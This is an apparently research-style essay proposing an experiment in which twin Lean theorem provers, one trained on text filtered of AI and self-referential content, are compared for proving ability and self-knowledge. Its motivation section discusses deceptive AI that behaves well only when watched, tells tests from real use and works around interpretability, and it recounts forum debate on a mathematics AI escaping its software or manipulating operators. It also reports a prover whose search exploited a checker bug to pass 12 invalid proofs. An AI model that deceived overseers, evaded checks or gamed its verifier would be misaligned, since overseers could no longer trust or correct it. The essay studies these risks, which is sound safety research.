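# Training a theorem prover on text without mentions of AI or of the prover itself

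## The proposal and its background

An automated theorem prover is a program that searches for a proof of a given mathematical statement. Since about 2020, researchers have been building provers around language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which learn by predicting text in a very large collection. Much of that text comes from the web, where people write a great deal about AI. So a model that learned its mathematics there has probably also learned something about what language models are, which companies make them, and how those companies train and test them.

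The proposed experiment would test whether a theorem prover needs self-knowledge, meaning information in the model about what it is, how it was made, what it can do or what situation it is in. Researchers would train two provers with the same design, computing budget and training procedure. One would learn from an ordinary corpus. The other would learn from the same corpus after a filter had removed text about AI and text that could tell the model about itself, such as a chatbot's remark that it is an AI. Both would then attempt the same mathematical problems and take the same tests of self-knowledge. If the filtered prover lacks self-knowledge but still proves about as much as the unfiltered one, then strong proving does not require this kind of self-knowledge. A large gap in proving ability would be harder to interpret, because the filter may also have removed useful mathematics.

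### How a language-model prover works

Many current provers write their proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. Lean displays a goal, which is a statement still in need of proof. The prover answers with a tactic, a short command that either settles the goal or replaces it with simpler ones, and the proof is complete when no goals remain. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, describe a small open prover of this sort and print one of the proofs it found. The theorem is that x² + 49 = (x + 7i)(x − 7i) for every complex number x, where i is the square root of −1. The proof has three lines:

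```
rw [← sub_eq_zero]
ring_nf
norm_num
```

The first line of the proof reduces the equality to showing that the difference between the two sides is zero. The second multiplies everything out and collects like terms, which cancels every x and leaves 49 + 49i² = 0. The third completes the arithmetic, using the fact that i² is −1. The prover's first version of the proof had thirty steps, many of which rearranged terms unnecessarily. A separate routine then tried deleting steps and kept each deletion that left the proof valid. It is hard to see how a fact about AI companies would have helped with any of this, and that is the intuition behind the experiment, although one easy identity is weak evidence for it.

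In pretraining, the first and largest stage of NanoProof's training, a network of about a billion parameters learned to predict 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mathematical and code-related web text. It then trained on 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib, the main human-written library of mathematics in Lean. Each step contains a goal, the tactic that closed or simplified it, and a number for how far away the end of the proof still was. The model learned from these examples to propose the next tactic and to estimate how much of the proof was left.

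The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the prover trains on its own successful proofs. It draws a problem from about 97,000 machine-translated Lean statements and suggests several tactics for an open goal. Lean runs them immediately, and the search discards those that fail. The remaining tactics form a tree, which lets the search work independently on separate goals, such as the two cases of a proof by induction. When the search has closed every goal it needs, it adds the finished proof to the new training data, with a higher reward for shallower proof trees. A scheduling rule gives fewer attempts to problems that the prover always solves or never solves. After 45 hours of this training, NanoProof could solve 50.8% of the test problems in MiniF2F, a benchmark of competition and undergraduate mathematics, with sixteen attempts at each.

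Stronger provers use many of the same ingredients. *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?* (2026) lists further training on proofs, repeated rounds of learning from the prover's own solutions, reinforcement learning and tree search among the methods of the leading Lean systems. But many of those systems start from a general language model that somebody else has pretrained, and Kripner and Straka point out that outsiders cannot inspect the pretraining corpus. This is a serious obstacle for the proposed experiment, because most text about AI would enter through a general web corpus, which the experimenters could not filter without access to it.

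The checker, Lean, works differently from the model. It treats a statement as a type, like "whole number" in an ordinary programming language, and a proof as a value of that type. Lean can mechanically confirm that an object is a proof of a statement, much as a compiler can confirm that 7 is a whole number. The result does not depend on what wrote the proof or what information it had.

### Why anyone would want an ignorant prover

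The proposal responds to a worry about deception. Training might produce a capable system that has an aim its makers did not intend and behaves well only while someone is watching. To keep this up, the system would have to know that it is a model in training and understand something about how training changes a model. It would also have to tell tests from real use and guess what its overseers look for. If they also examine its internal activity, it would need to know that such methods exist before it could work around them. Text on the web covers all of this, but very little of it can be deduced from mathematics, so a system trained without such text would have less information to use in planning a deception.

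A general assistant that knew nothing about AI could be much less useful. Some developers, for instance, want AI to help with safety research, and a model trained without that field's literature would be poorly suited to the work. This objection does not apply to a theorem prover, because its users want proofs from it. Mathematics is therefore an attractive field for trying the idea, perhaps the most attractive one.

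The proof checker, Lean, rejects wrong proofs, so what the prover knows about itself makes no difference to whether the theorem is true. A sceptic can argue that this is the assurance that matters. However, a person still has to judge whether the formal statement captures what they meant, and Lean does not check anything else the system might do on the computer where it runs.

Proof-checking software can also have bugs. Kripner and Straka found that the interface between their prover and Lean did not pass every piece of a proof to Lean's core checking program. During development, the prover produced 12 incorrect proofs of MiniF2F problems that the interface accepted. Lean itself rejects the one shown in their paper because a piece of it is missing. They repaired the interface so that it checks each new piece as a tactic supplies it, and also run every finished proof through Lean separately.

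The episode weakens the case for relying on a single checker, but it gives little support for keeping the prover ignorant of AI and of itself. The prover did not need to understand the interface to find the hole. It tried tactics, the checker accepted some invalid ones, and the search kept whatever was accepted. A prover trained on filtered text would presumably have found the same 12 proofs. Ignorance might prevent deliberate cheating, in which a system reasons about who is checking it and how, but there is no sign of that here.

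Filtering could also give developers false confidence. A filter will miss some mentions, and a capable prover may infer some of the missing information from the remaining text. Developers who believe that their prover has learned nothing about itself may then drop other precautions. Research on general language models gives this concern some support. Engels and Nanda (2026) report in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that removing examples of an unwanted trait from later training data often fails to remove the trait. Developers would therefore need to test directly whether the prover has learned about itself, rather than rely on the filter.

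### Where the idea comes from

The proposal descends from a July 2019 blog post, *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, in which Steven Byrnes (2019) imagined an oracle, meaning an AI that only answers questions, whose model of the world contains no concept of "me". Such a system might learn from news stories that a supercomputer in Mexico is running an AI project, but it would not conclude that it was that project, even if it was. To get a cure for cancer, a user would ask for the least improbable story in which somebody discovers one, and then try the treatment. Byrnes argued that such an oracle could hardly set out to manipulate people or preserve itself, since it would not know that it existed as a physical process.

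This is a different sort of ignorance from the prover's. The oracle could read everything about AI, including reports about itself, and would lack only the link between those facts and a self. When a commenter suggested scrubbing the training data, Byrnes agreed that this would be very hard and preferred to design the machine so that information about its own workings never reached its world-model. The prover experiment relies on scrubbing, the approach Byrnes turned down. The commenter had some experience of scrubbing data at an advertising-data company, which anonymised customer records to the legal standard for export but later found that it could still narrow each record down to about three people.

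Other readers doubted that anyone could build the oracle. One objected that accounting for your own effects on the world often helps you predict it, so a good enough predictor might develop a self-model whether or not its designers wanted one, and nobody could tell in advance whether it would. Another pointed out that evolution has no self-model, yet it produces things that preserve themselves very effectively.

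The objection from evolution seems to me the most relevant to provers, and distinguishing three cases makes it clearer. A system might do something self-preserving by accident, no more often than chance. It might do so by accident at first and then more and more often because the result was beneficial. Or it might do so from the start because it foresaw the result. The oracle was supposed to stay in the first case, and evolving bacteria are in the second. Reinforcement learning is also in the second, since it strengthens whatever behavior leads to reward, and the 12 faulty proofs look like a small example. Byrnes thought the oracle design was incompatible with reinforcement learning. Removing text about AI can at most make the third case less likely.

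In a follow-up sixteen days later, *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019), Byrnes called the self-unaware design "entirely unnecessary", arguing that an oracle trained purely by prediction could be safe without it under certain constraints. He added in a footnote that cutting off reflective information might make the system worse at modelling the world, because knowing how one came to believe something seems useful. He later attached a note saying that this whole direction no longer excited him. A comparison of twin provers could still look for a loss of ability similar to the one the footnote suggests.

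By 2023 the discussion had turned to training data. The bluntest version of the new proposal was to delete the main alignment forums and the machine-learning research papers before pretraining. Its advocates expected to lose little by removing the forums, which make up a tiny part of a modern corpus. They were less sure about the research papers, which might improve a model's general reasoning. If a developer later needed a model with knowledge of the field, it could first vet the model trained without this material, then train it on what was missing while monitoring it closely.

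People on the same forums had also discussed a narrow mathematics AI with no information about computers or humans. Its defenders held that pure mathematics gives even a very clever system too few clues about the physical world to escape its software or manipulate an operator. Some would have trained it on no human data, since nobody can derive the existence of the physical world from the axioms of arithmetic. Others would have allowed programming too, if someone first removed variable names and other hints of the outside world from the code.

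The critics replied that people cannot yet keep computers secure against human intruders, and that the developers of such a system would have to log in, measure it and debug it, which would give it a channel to them. They also questioned the use of a superhuman proof assistant, since learning from its proofs, and not just getting yes-or-no verdicts, would require much richer communication with it. Defenders of the proposal conceded that a mathematics AI might not protect anyone from other, more dangerous systems, but argued that it could still be relatively safe at a level of mathematical skill that would be worrying in a general system. The prover experiment is meant to support this narrower claim.

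The most recent contribution comes from Geodesic Research, a group that studies how pretraining data shapes model behaviour. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train and evaluate them*, Cam Tice (2026) argued in November that AI laboratories should consider filtering facts about specific training environments, evaluations and oversight methods out of the pretraining data of potentially dangerous models. This is narrower than filtering out all text about AI. Tice acknowledges that the case rests heavily on intuition and conceptual argument, and says that Geodesic is now running experiments.

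Nobody seems to have published this experiment on a prover. Searches of research papers, the web and the news up to early December 2026 found no pair of provers that differ only in whether such mentions were filtered from their training text. In the closest study, *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter general language models, some on data that included discussion of AI and others on data with most of it removed.

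Some provers have been trained without any human prose. *Training a First-Order Theorem Prover from Synthetic Data* (2021) describes one that learned only from computer-generated theorems, with no human input except axioms. It beat E, a leading conventional prover, on similar computer-generated problems, and some of its skill carried over to theorems written by humans. The agent in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) went further and set its own problems, starting from the axioms. It got steadily better at textbook logic and at the Natural Number Game, a popular introduction to formal proof. One of its best results, which only the final version of the agent reached, was a proof that (n + 1) + m equals (n + m) + 1, which is far simpler than competition mathematics. Neither prover was compared with an otherwise identical one trained on ordinary text, so these results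 don't show how much such text would have helped.

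## What self-knowledge a prover might need, and what the experiment can show

### Four kinds of self-knowledge

A prover could have facts about AI in general. Separately, it could believe that it is an AI system itself. The oracle in Byrnes's 2019 post was supposed to have the facts without this belief. A prover could also have estimates of its own ability, such as which lemmas (intermediate results) it can prove and how long each would take. Finally, it could have a record of what it has tried on the current problem, what worked and what remains.

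A prover learns facts about AI almost entirely from text. The belief "I am a language model" depends on those facts, since a system without the concept of a language model cannot apply it to itself. Removing text that mentions AI should therefore weaken both the knowledge and the belief. The prover's ability estimates and progress records come mostly from its own attempts, which happen after the text has been filtered.

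The clearest example is the critic in a tree-search prover, the part that estimates how much of the proof is left. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) defines this estimate for AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind prover. Each tactic subtracts one point, and when a goal splits into several, only the longest branch counts. Suppose a proof by induction leaves two cases, one needing three more tactics and the other five. The value is then −5, and it was −6 before the tactic that made the split.

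The critic in AlphaProof first learned its estimates from about 300,000 steps in human-written Mathlib proofs, so they reflected the length of human proofs. Reinforcement learning then adjusted them to fit AlphaProof's own proofs. If AlphaProof had learned to prove a kind of inequality in one tactic where a human author needs ten, the critic's estimate for such goals would have moved from −10 towards −1. That estimate is information about the prover's own ability, even if the network has no notion of a self. It appears nowhere in the pretraining corpus, so filtering the text can't remove it. The information is limited because the examples come from successful attempts. The critic learns how long a successful proof will be, but isn't directly taught how often the prover fails.

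General language models seem to form similar estimates without a separate critic. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on models' internal activity from before the models began to answer. The classifiers predicted success on mathematics and coding tasks much better than the question's length or wording did. The models' estimates of difficulty also differed from human ones, and the difference grew with longer reasoning. If the models had merely learned these estimates from what people write about hard problems, one would expect a closer match.

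The record of progress is often outside the network. In a tree search, the record is the search tree, which an ordinary program maintains. Kripner and Straka's network receives only the open goals, while the scheduling rule keeps count of past attempts.

The separation is not perfect, because a model can also pick up beliefs about its ability by reading, and these may be wrong. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes a possible case. A staff member asked an unreleased version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about the zeros of a certain function. Its first 650 ideas failed. After further prompting, much of it encouragement, it raised the share of zeros proven to satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic suggests that Claude was sceptical at first, possibly because its training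 had taught it about the difficulty of open problems and the limitations of AI. Nobody reports a comparison run without the encouragement, so this is a guess. If it is right, filtering out text about AI would have removed only part of the handicap, because text about the difficulty of open problems would have remained.

### Why a strong prover might need self-knowledge

The best argument that a prover needs self-knowledge starts from its limited time. A prover with forty lemmas and a fixed budget has to decide which to attempt again. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) bases this decision on the chance that the next attempt will be the first to succeed. If each attempt at a lemma succeeds with probability p, that chance is p(1 − p)^k for attempt k + 1. So if a lemma has already been allotted three attempts, the chance for a fourth is about 0.11 when p is 0.25. It is only 0.01 for a nearly hopeless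 lemma with p = 0.01, and 0.001 for an easy one with p = 0.9, which the first three attempts will almost certainly have proved.

That calculation fixes the attempts in advance, but a checker such as Lean shows immediately whether each attempt succeeded. The prover can therefore drop solved lemmas and, after each failure, lower its estimated chance of proving that lemma. It should next try whichever unsolved lemma now has the best chance. If it has no information to tell the lemmas apart, it can do no better than try them in turn.

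Bae tested this by replaying stored attempts. For a small model on hard mathematics problems, with an average budget of 16 attempts per problem, trying the problems in turn solved 14%, while using a related model's past success rates to choose the next problem solved 27%. On MiniF2F problems in Lean, a stronger model gained only about 2 points over a baseline of 40%, and a common rule that gives harder problems more attempts lost 4.4 points. Ability estimates can evidently matter a great deal when the model can't solve most of the problems.

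But the useful estimates came from logs of earlier runs. When Bae had two strong language models judge difficulty from the problem text, their judgments improved the small models' scores by at most 1.7 points. This is a good argument for self-knowledge, but the filter would not remove the information it concerns.

Training on text about AI does not seem to teach a model to ration its effort, either. The reasoning models in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) had presumably been trained on plenty of text about language models and their limits, yet they failed to ration their effort across the questions of an exam. On twenty-question exams outside mathematics, 96–100% of runs used all 3,000 tokens allowed. Asking for an explicit plan helped open models somewhat in mathematics and made little difference elsewhere. *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute* (2025) argues that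 models in general need introspection to use computing time well. Its method uses spare outputs of the network to predict an answer's likely reward and the computation it will take, much as a critic does.

A prover might also need to know its typical errors so that it can look for them, but developers can reduce some of these errors without having it read about the weaknesses of neural networks. Kripner and Straka noticed that their model often proposed the same tactic several times for one goal. They forced the first token of its suggestions to vary, which raised its score by 2 points on MiniF2F validation problems with a small search budget. *TacticZero* (2021), an earlier prover that learned from theorem statements without human proofs, discouraged repetition during training by deducting 0.1 from the reward when a tactic left the goals unchanged.

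This reply is harder to make for long projects. A system that works for days alongside many copies of itself has to keep track of what the copies have done, decide which of their claims to trust, and judge when to abandon a plan. No designer can foresee all the errors the system will make.

### The formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem

In August 2026 a team of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The work took 11 days and produced about 13 million lines of Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, published that September, includes excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The excerpts are evidence that certain kinds of reasoning occurred, but they can't show how common each kind was, because Claude chose most of them around important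 or striking moments.

The agents' estimates of how long their work would take were mostly far too long. On the morning of Day 5, their shared plan allowed "1–3 weeks" for the rest of Mazur's theorem, one of the main ingredients. They finished it that evening. On Day 10, one agent handed another a step marked "weeks". The step took two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part.

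On Day 4 an agent objected that another agent's estimate of days for a lemma was too short, because the proof relied on Ribet's level-lowering theorem and the project's estimate for that theorem was months. The agent was right that the lemma as stated needed the theorem. But the estimate of months was far too long, because a week later the agents finished the case of Ribet's theorem that they needed.

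These look like human timescales, perhaps absorbed from what mathematicians write about such work, although the excerpts do not show where they came from. The project succeeded even though its forecasts of its own speed were poor. Rougher judgments of effort may still have helped. On Day 10, an agent set aside a difficult statement rather than "sink a night into it" and substituted a version for which the tools existed. In an excerpt from Day 9, Claude abandoned an elegant argument as "too heavy" because a theorem it needed was not yet available. Both decisions depended largely on which results the agents had available, and a prover could get that information from the library.

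The mistakes make a better case for self-knowledge. On Day 11 an agent cancelled a factor from the wrong side of an equation, which is valid only if the factor has a property this one lacked. It noticed and redid the step. Less than three hours later, an agent found that a lemma it had approved rested on the same confusion, wrote "Own-miss" and decided to post a correction. An agent that knew it was prone to this mistake could have looked for it earlier. But another agent's objection prompted the second check, and working through the algebra confirmed the error.

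Earlier that day, a reviewer had approved a false lemma. Another agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the reviewer had checked only by argument. Nobody had yet written a proof that used the lemma, so finding the error then probably saved work. The lesson, to calculate where possible, would be just as useful to a human referee.

No agent in the excerpts from the run gives being a language model as a reason for a decision. The agents doubt their memory of published papers, check one another's statements and warn against over-claiming. A reasoner could do all this knowing only that it sometimes makes mistakes. This is weak evidence against the idea that a prover needs to know it is a language model, since people doing algebra rarely mention that they are human, and a belief can shape reasoning without being stated.

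Among the kinds of self-knowledge a prover might need, the evidence is strongest for a record of progress. Several early attempts at the formalization failed. Anthropic reports that the agents had some success but quickly lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. *Prove2Me* (2026), an account by Columbia University's DAPLab, adds that they duplicated work.

The successful attempt used Prove2Me, a platform where agents post theorem statements and proofs. The platform keeps a graph of which statements depend on which, and the agents used it to choose what to prove next. Chen, Lu and colleagues explain in *Prove2Me* (2026) that a proof on the platform may rely on statements nobody has proved yet. Once those are all proved, the platform automatically marks the larger theorem as proved. An agent can therefore work on a lemma without loading the theorem that needs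 it.

The platform also sped up compilation and made earlier results searchable, and nobody has tested these changes separately. Still, the failures strongly suggest that a project of this size needs a good record of its own progress. That record was in a database outside the model, so filtering the training text would not affect it.

On such a platform, each agent asks its human user during setup which role to take. A filtered prover able to follow the setup instructions would read in them much of what the filter had removed from its training text, so someone would first have to rewrite the instructions in neutral terms.

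### Why the proof state may be enough

A prover arguably needs no self-knowledge, because in a system like Lean, whether a tactic closes a goal depends only on the proof state and the library that Lean has loaded. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defines a proof state as a record of the goals and the local hypotheses. Any goal that tactics can prove has a shortest sequence of tactics that proves it, and that sequence is the same for every prover. A perfect prover could map each proof state to the right next tactic, and information about itself would add nothing.

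Real provers are imperfect, and estimating their own ability helps them choose among attempts that may fail. The argument also shows only that a perfect rule exists, and training might never find anything close to it. So the case needs examples of strong provers that work without self-knowledge.

AlphaProof is a partial example. Its network takes only the proof state as input at each step. It solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after days of further training on variants of each problem. But it had first learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, some of which may have concerned AI.

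The original AlphaGeometry, also from Google DeepMind, is a cleaner case. It pairs a symbolic engine, which derives consequences from a diagram, with a language model, which suggests extra points to add. The model was trained from scratch on 100 million computer-generated examples. These were written in a special language whose nine basic predicates can express statements such as "these three points lie on a line", but not that something is an AI.

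*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports that this system solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems that its language could express. The average gold medallist solved 25.9, and the symbolic engine alone solved 14. For that class of problems, the necessity claim already looks false, because the system was strong despite having no facts about AI from which to form a belief about what it was.

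The same system solved 27 of a broader set of 50 problems, about as many as an average bronze medallist. Its successor, AlphaGeometry2, solved 42, more than the average gold medallist, but some of its language models started from Gemini models already trained on mathematics in ordinary language. A sceptic can fairly say that geometry is narrow and that the symbolic engine does much of the reasoning. The proposed experiment would test the claim on a prover that works across all of Mathlib.

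A prover may not even need a critic. Kripner and Straka cite BFS-Prover, which solved 73% of the MiniF2F test problems without a learned critic. Its developers argue that, with a large pretrained model, a simple search can outperform a more elaborate one that uses a critic. Their search still has to rank its options by some score, so it may contain another kind of ability estimate.

### The four possible outcomes

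The experiment would show whether tests find that the filtered prover knows facts about AI or believes it is an AI, and whether it proves about as much as its unfiltered twin. The table assumes that the twin is strong, since matching a weak prover would show little.

| | Filtered prover is about as strong as its twin | Filtered prover is much weaker |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests find it ignorant** | Proving at this level does not require facts about AI or the belief "I am an AI" | Little follows, because the filter may have removed useful mathematics |
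| **Tests find it is not ignorant** | The filter missed text, or the prover inferred what was missing; necessity stays open | Filtering reduced proving ability without producing ignorance; necessity stays open |

The claim under test is that every prover at a given level of strength has facts about AI and believes that it is an AI. A single prover that was this strong but ignorant of both would refute the claim, provided that the tests of its ignorance were good. It would not rule out a need for other kinds of self-knowledge, because the prover would still have its critic and its search tree. Testing whether it needed those would require a separate experiment that removed them.

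The necessity claim predicts a weak and ignorant prover, but that result could have more mundane explanations. One is that the filter removed useful mathematics, since some mathematics is about machine learning. One of the textbooks that agents have formalized on Prove2Me is *Bandit Algorithms*, on the theory of choosing repeatedly among options with unknown rewards. A filter aimed at text about machine learning could easily delete such a book, along with the probability theory in it. Distinguishing the effect of this loss from the effect of losing self-knowledge would require at least a control for the lost mathematics.

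A strong prover might know about AI despite the filter simply because more capable models may be better at inferring things, including things they have no use for. Finding this knowledge in a strong prover therefore wouldn't show that strong proving needs it. Restoring some of the removed text would be a better test. If proving ability fell when the filter removed text about AI, and recovered when researchers put back only the parts with no mathematical content, it would start to look plausible that strong proving needs this knowledge.

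The remaining outcome, a weak prover that is not ignorant, would be the most discouraging for a developer, because the filter would have made the prover worse at proving without making it ignorant.

### Whether a small result bears on frontier mathematics

Most research groups could afford this experiment only at a small scale, and critics may object that success at that scale would show nothing about frontier work. They are right that the result would be limited. If a filtered prover solves half of MiniF2F, that shows only that solving half of MiniF2F does not require facts about AI. Jiang and colleagues warn against treating benchmark scores, finished formalization projects and research claims as successive levels of a single ability. Hubert and colleagues similarly note that AlphaProof has succeeded mainly on competition problems, which use a fixed set of concepts, whereas research mathematics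 also requires inventing new ones. The system that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem was a general-purpose model, and no prover that had never read about AI has completed a comparable project.

Even so, "nothing" is too strong, because large formal proofs are made of small ones. The Fermat proof contains 29,511 theorems, and Prove2Me checked each proof separately against the statements it relied on. An ignorant prover that could prove a good share of such statements would be doing part of a frontier project. People, or another system, could write the definitions and decide what to attempt. Whether dividing the work this way would be efficient is unknown, since the Claude agents did both jobs.

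Anyone who raises the objection also has to explain what changes with scale. If budgeting and coordination become more important, the Fermat run suggests that they depend mainly on ability estimates and a shared record of progress, which a text filter hardly affects. If inventing concepts becomes more important, it is not obvious why any mathematician would need facts about AI companies to do it. The more plausible worry is that text about machine learning teaches general reasoning skills that matter more on harder problems. Filtering out that text would then remove useful training, but this would not show that the prover needed to know what it was.

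Researchers could also test the objection on projects between MiniF2F and Fermat in size. Chen and colleagues report that four agents on one consumer subscription produced 17,000 lines of Lean in a week from a textbook on linear optimization. Filtered and unfiltered provers strong enough for such work could attempt the same project, with the same dependency graph and neutral instructions. If the filtered prover roughly matched the unfiltered one on the benchmark but did much worse on the project, that would be the first real evidence for the objection.

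## Choosing the prover and the standard it must meet

### Why existing open provers are unsuitable

Strong open provers start from large language models that have already learned from unfiltered text, most of which outsiders cannot inspect. The cheapest experiment, repeating only the prover's own training on filtered text, would therefore still produce a model that had learned from unfiltered text. BFS-Prover began as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from Alibaba's Qwen family of language models, whose pretraining Kripner and Straka put at about 18 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 was trained further from a model with 671 billion parameters, and Goedel-Prover-V2 also started from a large pretrained model.

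A corpus of trillions of tokens almost certainly contains a great deal about AI. Experimenters could filter the proofs that a prover trains on later, but the model would already have learned from that corpus.

*Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of provers released with training data for the later stages, including about 800,000 examples built around Lean-checked proofs. The first of these stages uses LoRA, which trains small additions to an existing network and leaves its original weights unchanged, so whatever the network had learned about AI stays in it. The data is also a possible source of leaks (targeted information that reaches the model despite the filter), because Qwen models wrote many of the problem variants and Goedel-Prover-V2 wrote proofs for them, and all of these models had been trained on unfiltered text.

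So the filtered prover has to start from random weights, and so does its unfiltered twin.

A prover trained on no human text would need no filter. The agent in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* learned this way, but it proved only elementary facts. Because it had no text to filter, there is also no unfiltered version to compare it with, so it can't be used to test whether a prover that learns from prose would perform worse without the text about AI.

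### NanoProof as the template

NanoProof, which Kripner and Straka released in October 2026, is the most practical starting point. They trained it from scratch and published the data, code and weights. It is small enough for a university group to retrain, and its design keeps most human prose in one stage, where it can be filtered.

That stage is pretraining, which uses the first 10 billion tokens of Nemotron-CC-Math-4+, a public collection of web text from Nvidia. The wider collection contains about 133 billion tokens. If the filter deletes 3% of the text, the experimenters can replace what was deleted with filtered text from beyond the first 10 billion tokens, so that both twins train on the same amount.

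For the next stage, Kripner and Straka converted human-written proofs from Mathlib into 92,927 proof trees. These proofs often put several operations into one command, which the conversion splits into single steps. It then runs each tree in Lean and discards any that fail, which removed 9.5% of Mathlib's tactic proofs. They trained on 258,000 of the resulting 287,000 steps and kept the rest for validation. These steps leave very little room for remarks about computers or AI.

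They also tried an extra stage between these two, on 64 million tokens of Lean code from GitHub. It brought no improvement, so they left it out of the final run. This helps the experiment, since somebody would have had to filter the comments in that code.

The 96,967 statements for reinforcement learning come from NuminaMath-LEAN, a public dataset. Another language model translated them into Lean, but the only words it could easily pass on to the prover are names, such as those of hypotheses. Kripner and Straka already rename hypotheses at random during training to add variety, and the experimenters could rename all of them. The prover repeatedly collects about 100 new proof steps and updates its network twice. Mathlib steps make up 10% of the training data to keep the prover from drifting too far from human proofs.

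During search, NanoProof samples six tactics at a time, each at most 24 tokens long. It never writes out its reasoning in English. In the final MiniF2F test, it made sixteen attempts at each problem, with 512 search iterations per attempt.

The experimenters should train several copies of each twin from scratch, which is more repetition than in the original work. There, three runs of reinforcement learning scored between 51.2% and 51.6% on the validation problems, but all three started from the same network, already trained on the web text and Mathlib. The twins would differ from the start of training because the filter changes the web text, and nobody has measured how much NanoProof's score varies when all of its training is repeated.

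NanoProof may have learned hardly anything about AI, since it has only a billion parameters and was trained on 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. Its weights are public, so anyone can test this before training a new prover. If the test confirms it, then a prover at NanoProof's level doesn't need facts about AI, and the experiment's question is answered at that level without a filter. Training a filtered twin would then be nearly pointless, because there would be so little knowledge to remove. Studying the effects of filtering would require a larger network or more text.

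I think it is fair to object that NanoProof makes the experiment too easy. Goedel-Prover-V2 and many other strong provers reason at length before they write a proof, and if self-knowledge helps anywhere, it is probably in that reasoning. NanoProof emits 24-token commands, so it has no place to use self-knowledge. A larger search-based prover would not fully answer this objection.

The alternative is to train a prover from scratch that reasons in words. It would need many examples of worked reasoning, which are easiest to get from a general language model, as Leang and colleagues did. Those examples would also have to go through the filter. A search-based prover gives a cleaner first test but leaves the question open for provers that reason in words.

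### AlphaProof, a similar design at a much larger scale

NanoProof's search closely follows AlphaProof's, so comparing the two gives some idea of what the same approach can do with more resources. AlphaProof's network is moderate in size. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper on a benchmark that Google DeepMind maintains, puts it at 3 billion parameters. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) puts it at 30 billion, but DeepMind's own figure is more likely to be right. AlphaProof's training text was 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, 30 times as much as NanoProof's.

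The difference in total computation is far greater. Kripner and Straka estimate it by multiplying the hours of chip use by each chip's maximum speed:

- NanoProof used about 3.8 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, including its final test.
- AlphaProof used about 2.4 × 10²⁵, or roughly 63,000 times as many.

Some of that gap arises because the totals cover different work. AlphaProof's total includes 100,000 TPU-days (days of work by one of Google's AI chips) spent translating problems into Lean, and 500 TPU-days of further training for each test problem. NanoProof used statements that others had translated, and nobody has published how much compute that translation took. If we count only AlphaProof's 80,000 TPU-days of reinforcement learning, the ratio is still about 17,000.

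This estimate allots ten TPU-days to pretraining, which looks too low. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, even one pass through the text would need several times as much. Pretraining, the only part that the filter directly changes, would still be a tiny part of the total. Nearly all of the money for an experiment at AlphaProof's scale would therefore go to stages that are identical for both twins.

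*Formal Conjectures* also tests a slightly improved AlphaProof against general models on 100 Lean statements. Without the compute-intensive extra training for each problem, AlphaProof proved 43.1% with 1,000 search simulations per problem and 48.7% with 16,000. General models proved between 22% and 39% in a single reply. With Lean tools and several rounds of feedback, three of them proved between 59% and 68%.

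This puts a specialised 3-billion-parameter network surprisingly close to general models from 2026. But only 50 of the benchmark's 100 statements are research results. Another 43 are sanity checks and basic lemmas about new definitions, and seven come from textbooks, so the scores are a weaker measure of research mathematics than the benchmark's name suggests.

DeepMind's newer AlphaProof Nexus, in which the general model Gemini 3.1 Pro can call AlphaProof for parts of a proof, reached 66%. Gemini alone proved 22% in a single reply. The paper has no result for Gemini with Lean tools but without AlphaProof, so AlphaProof's share of the increase is unknown. Claude Opus 5 reached 68% with Lean tools and no specialised prover.

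### What "competitive" should mean

The experiment succeeds only if the filtered prover matches its unfiltered twin and the twin is good by some outside standard. How good it must be depends on the claim the experimenters want to make. Three standards seem reasonable, which I will call the small-scale, specialist and research standards.

The small-scale standard is the best prover trained from scratch with comparable computing power. At NanoProof's budget, this appears to be NanoProof. It scored higher on MiniF2F than HyperTree Proof Search, an earlier system from Meta that used roughly 90 times as much compute, and a successor called ABEL, which used roughly 7 times as much. The unfiltered twin should therefore reach about 50% on the MiniF2F test problems with the same search budget. A score of 35% would probably be due to a fault in the reproduction.

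The best systems built specifically to write formal proofs set the specialist standard. They score much higher on MiniF2F, and several have also attempted PutnamBench, a collection of 672 Lean problems from a hard undergraduate competition. The scores in the table come from Kripner and Straka, Leang and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues, and *Goedel-Architect* (2026). A dash means these sources give no figure.

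| Prover | MiniF2F test | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|
| NanoProof | 50.8% (16 searches) | Too hard for it |
| BFS-Prover | 73.0% | — |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 82.4% (32 attempts), 88.9% (8,192) | — |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 88.1% (32 attempts), 92.6% (1,024) | 13.0% (184 attempts) |
| Pythagoras-Prover, 32 billion parameters | 93.0% | 13.8% |
| Seed-Prover | 99.6% | 50.4% |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | — | 87.9% |

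These numbers don't form a proper ranking. An attempt by Goedel-Prover-V2 is one complete proof, while an attempt by NanoProof is a tree search. Jiang and colleagues note that such different search budgets generally can't be converted into each other. The provers also used different versions of Lean and of the problems. The experimenters can at least keep the type of attempt, the search budget, and the versions of Lean and the problems the same for the twins.

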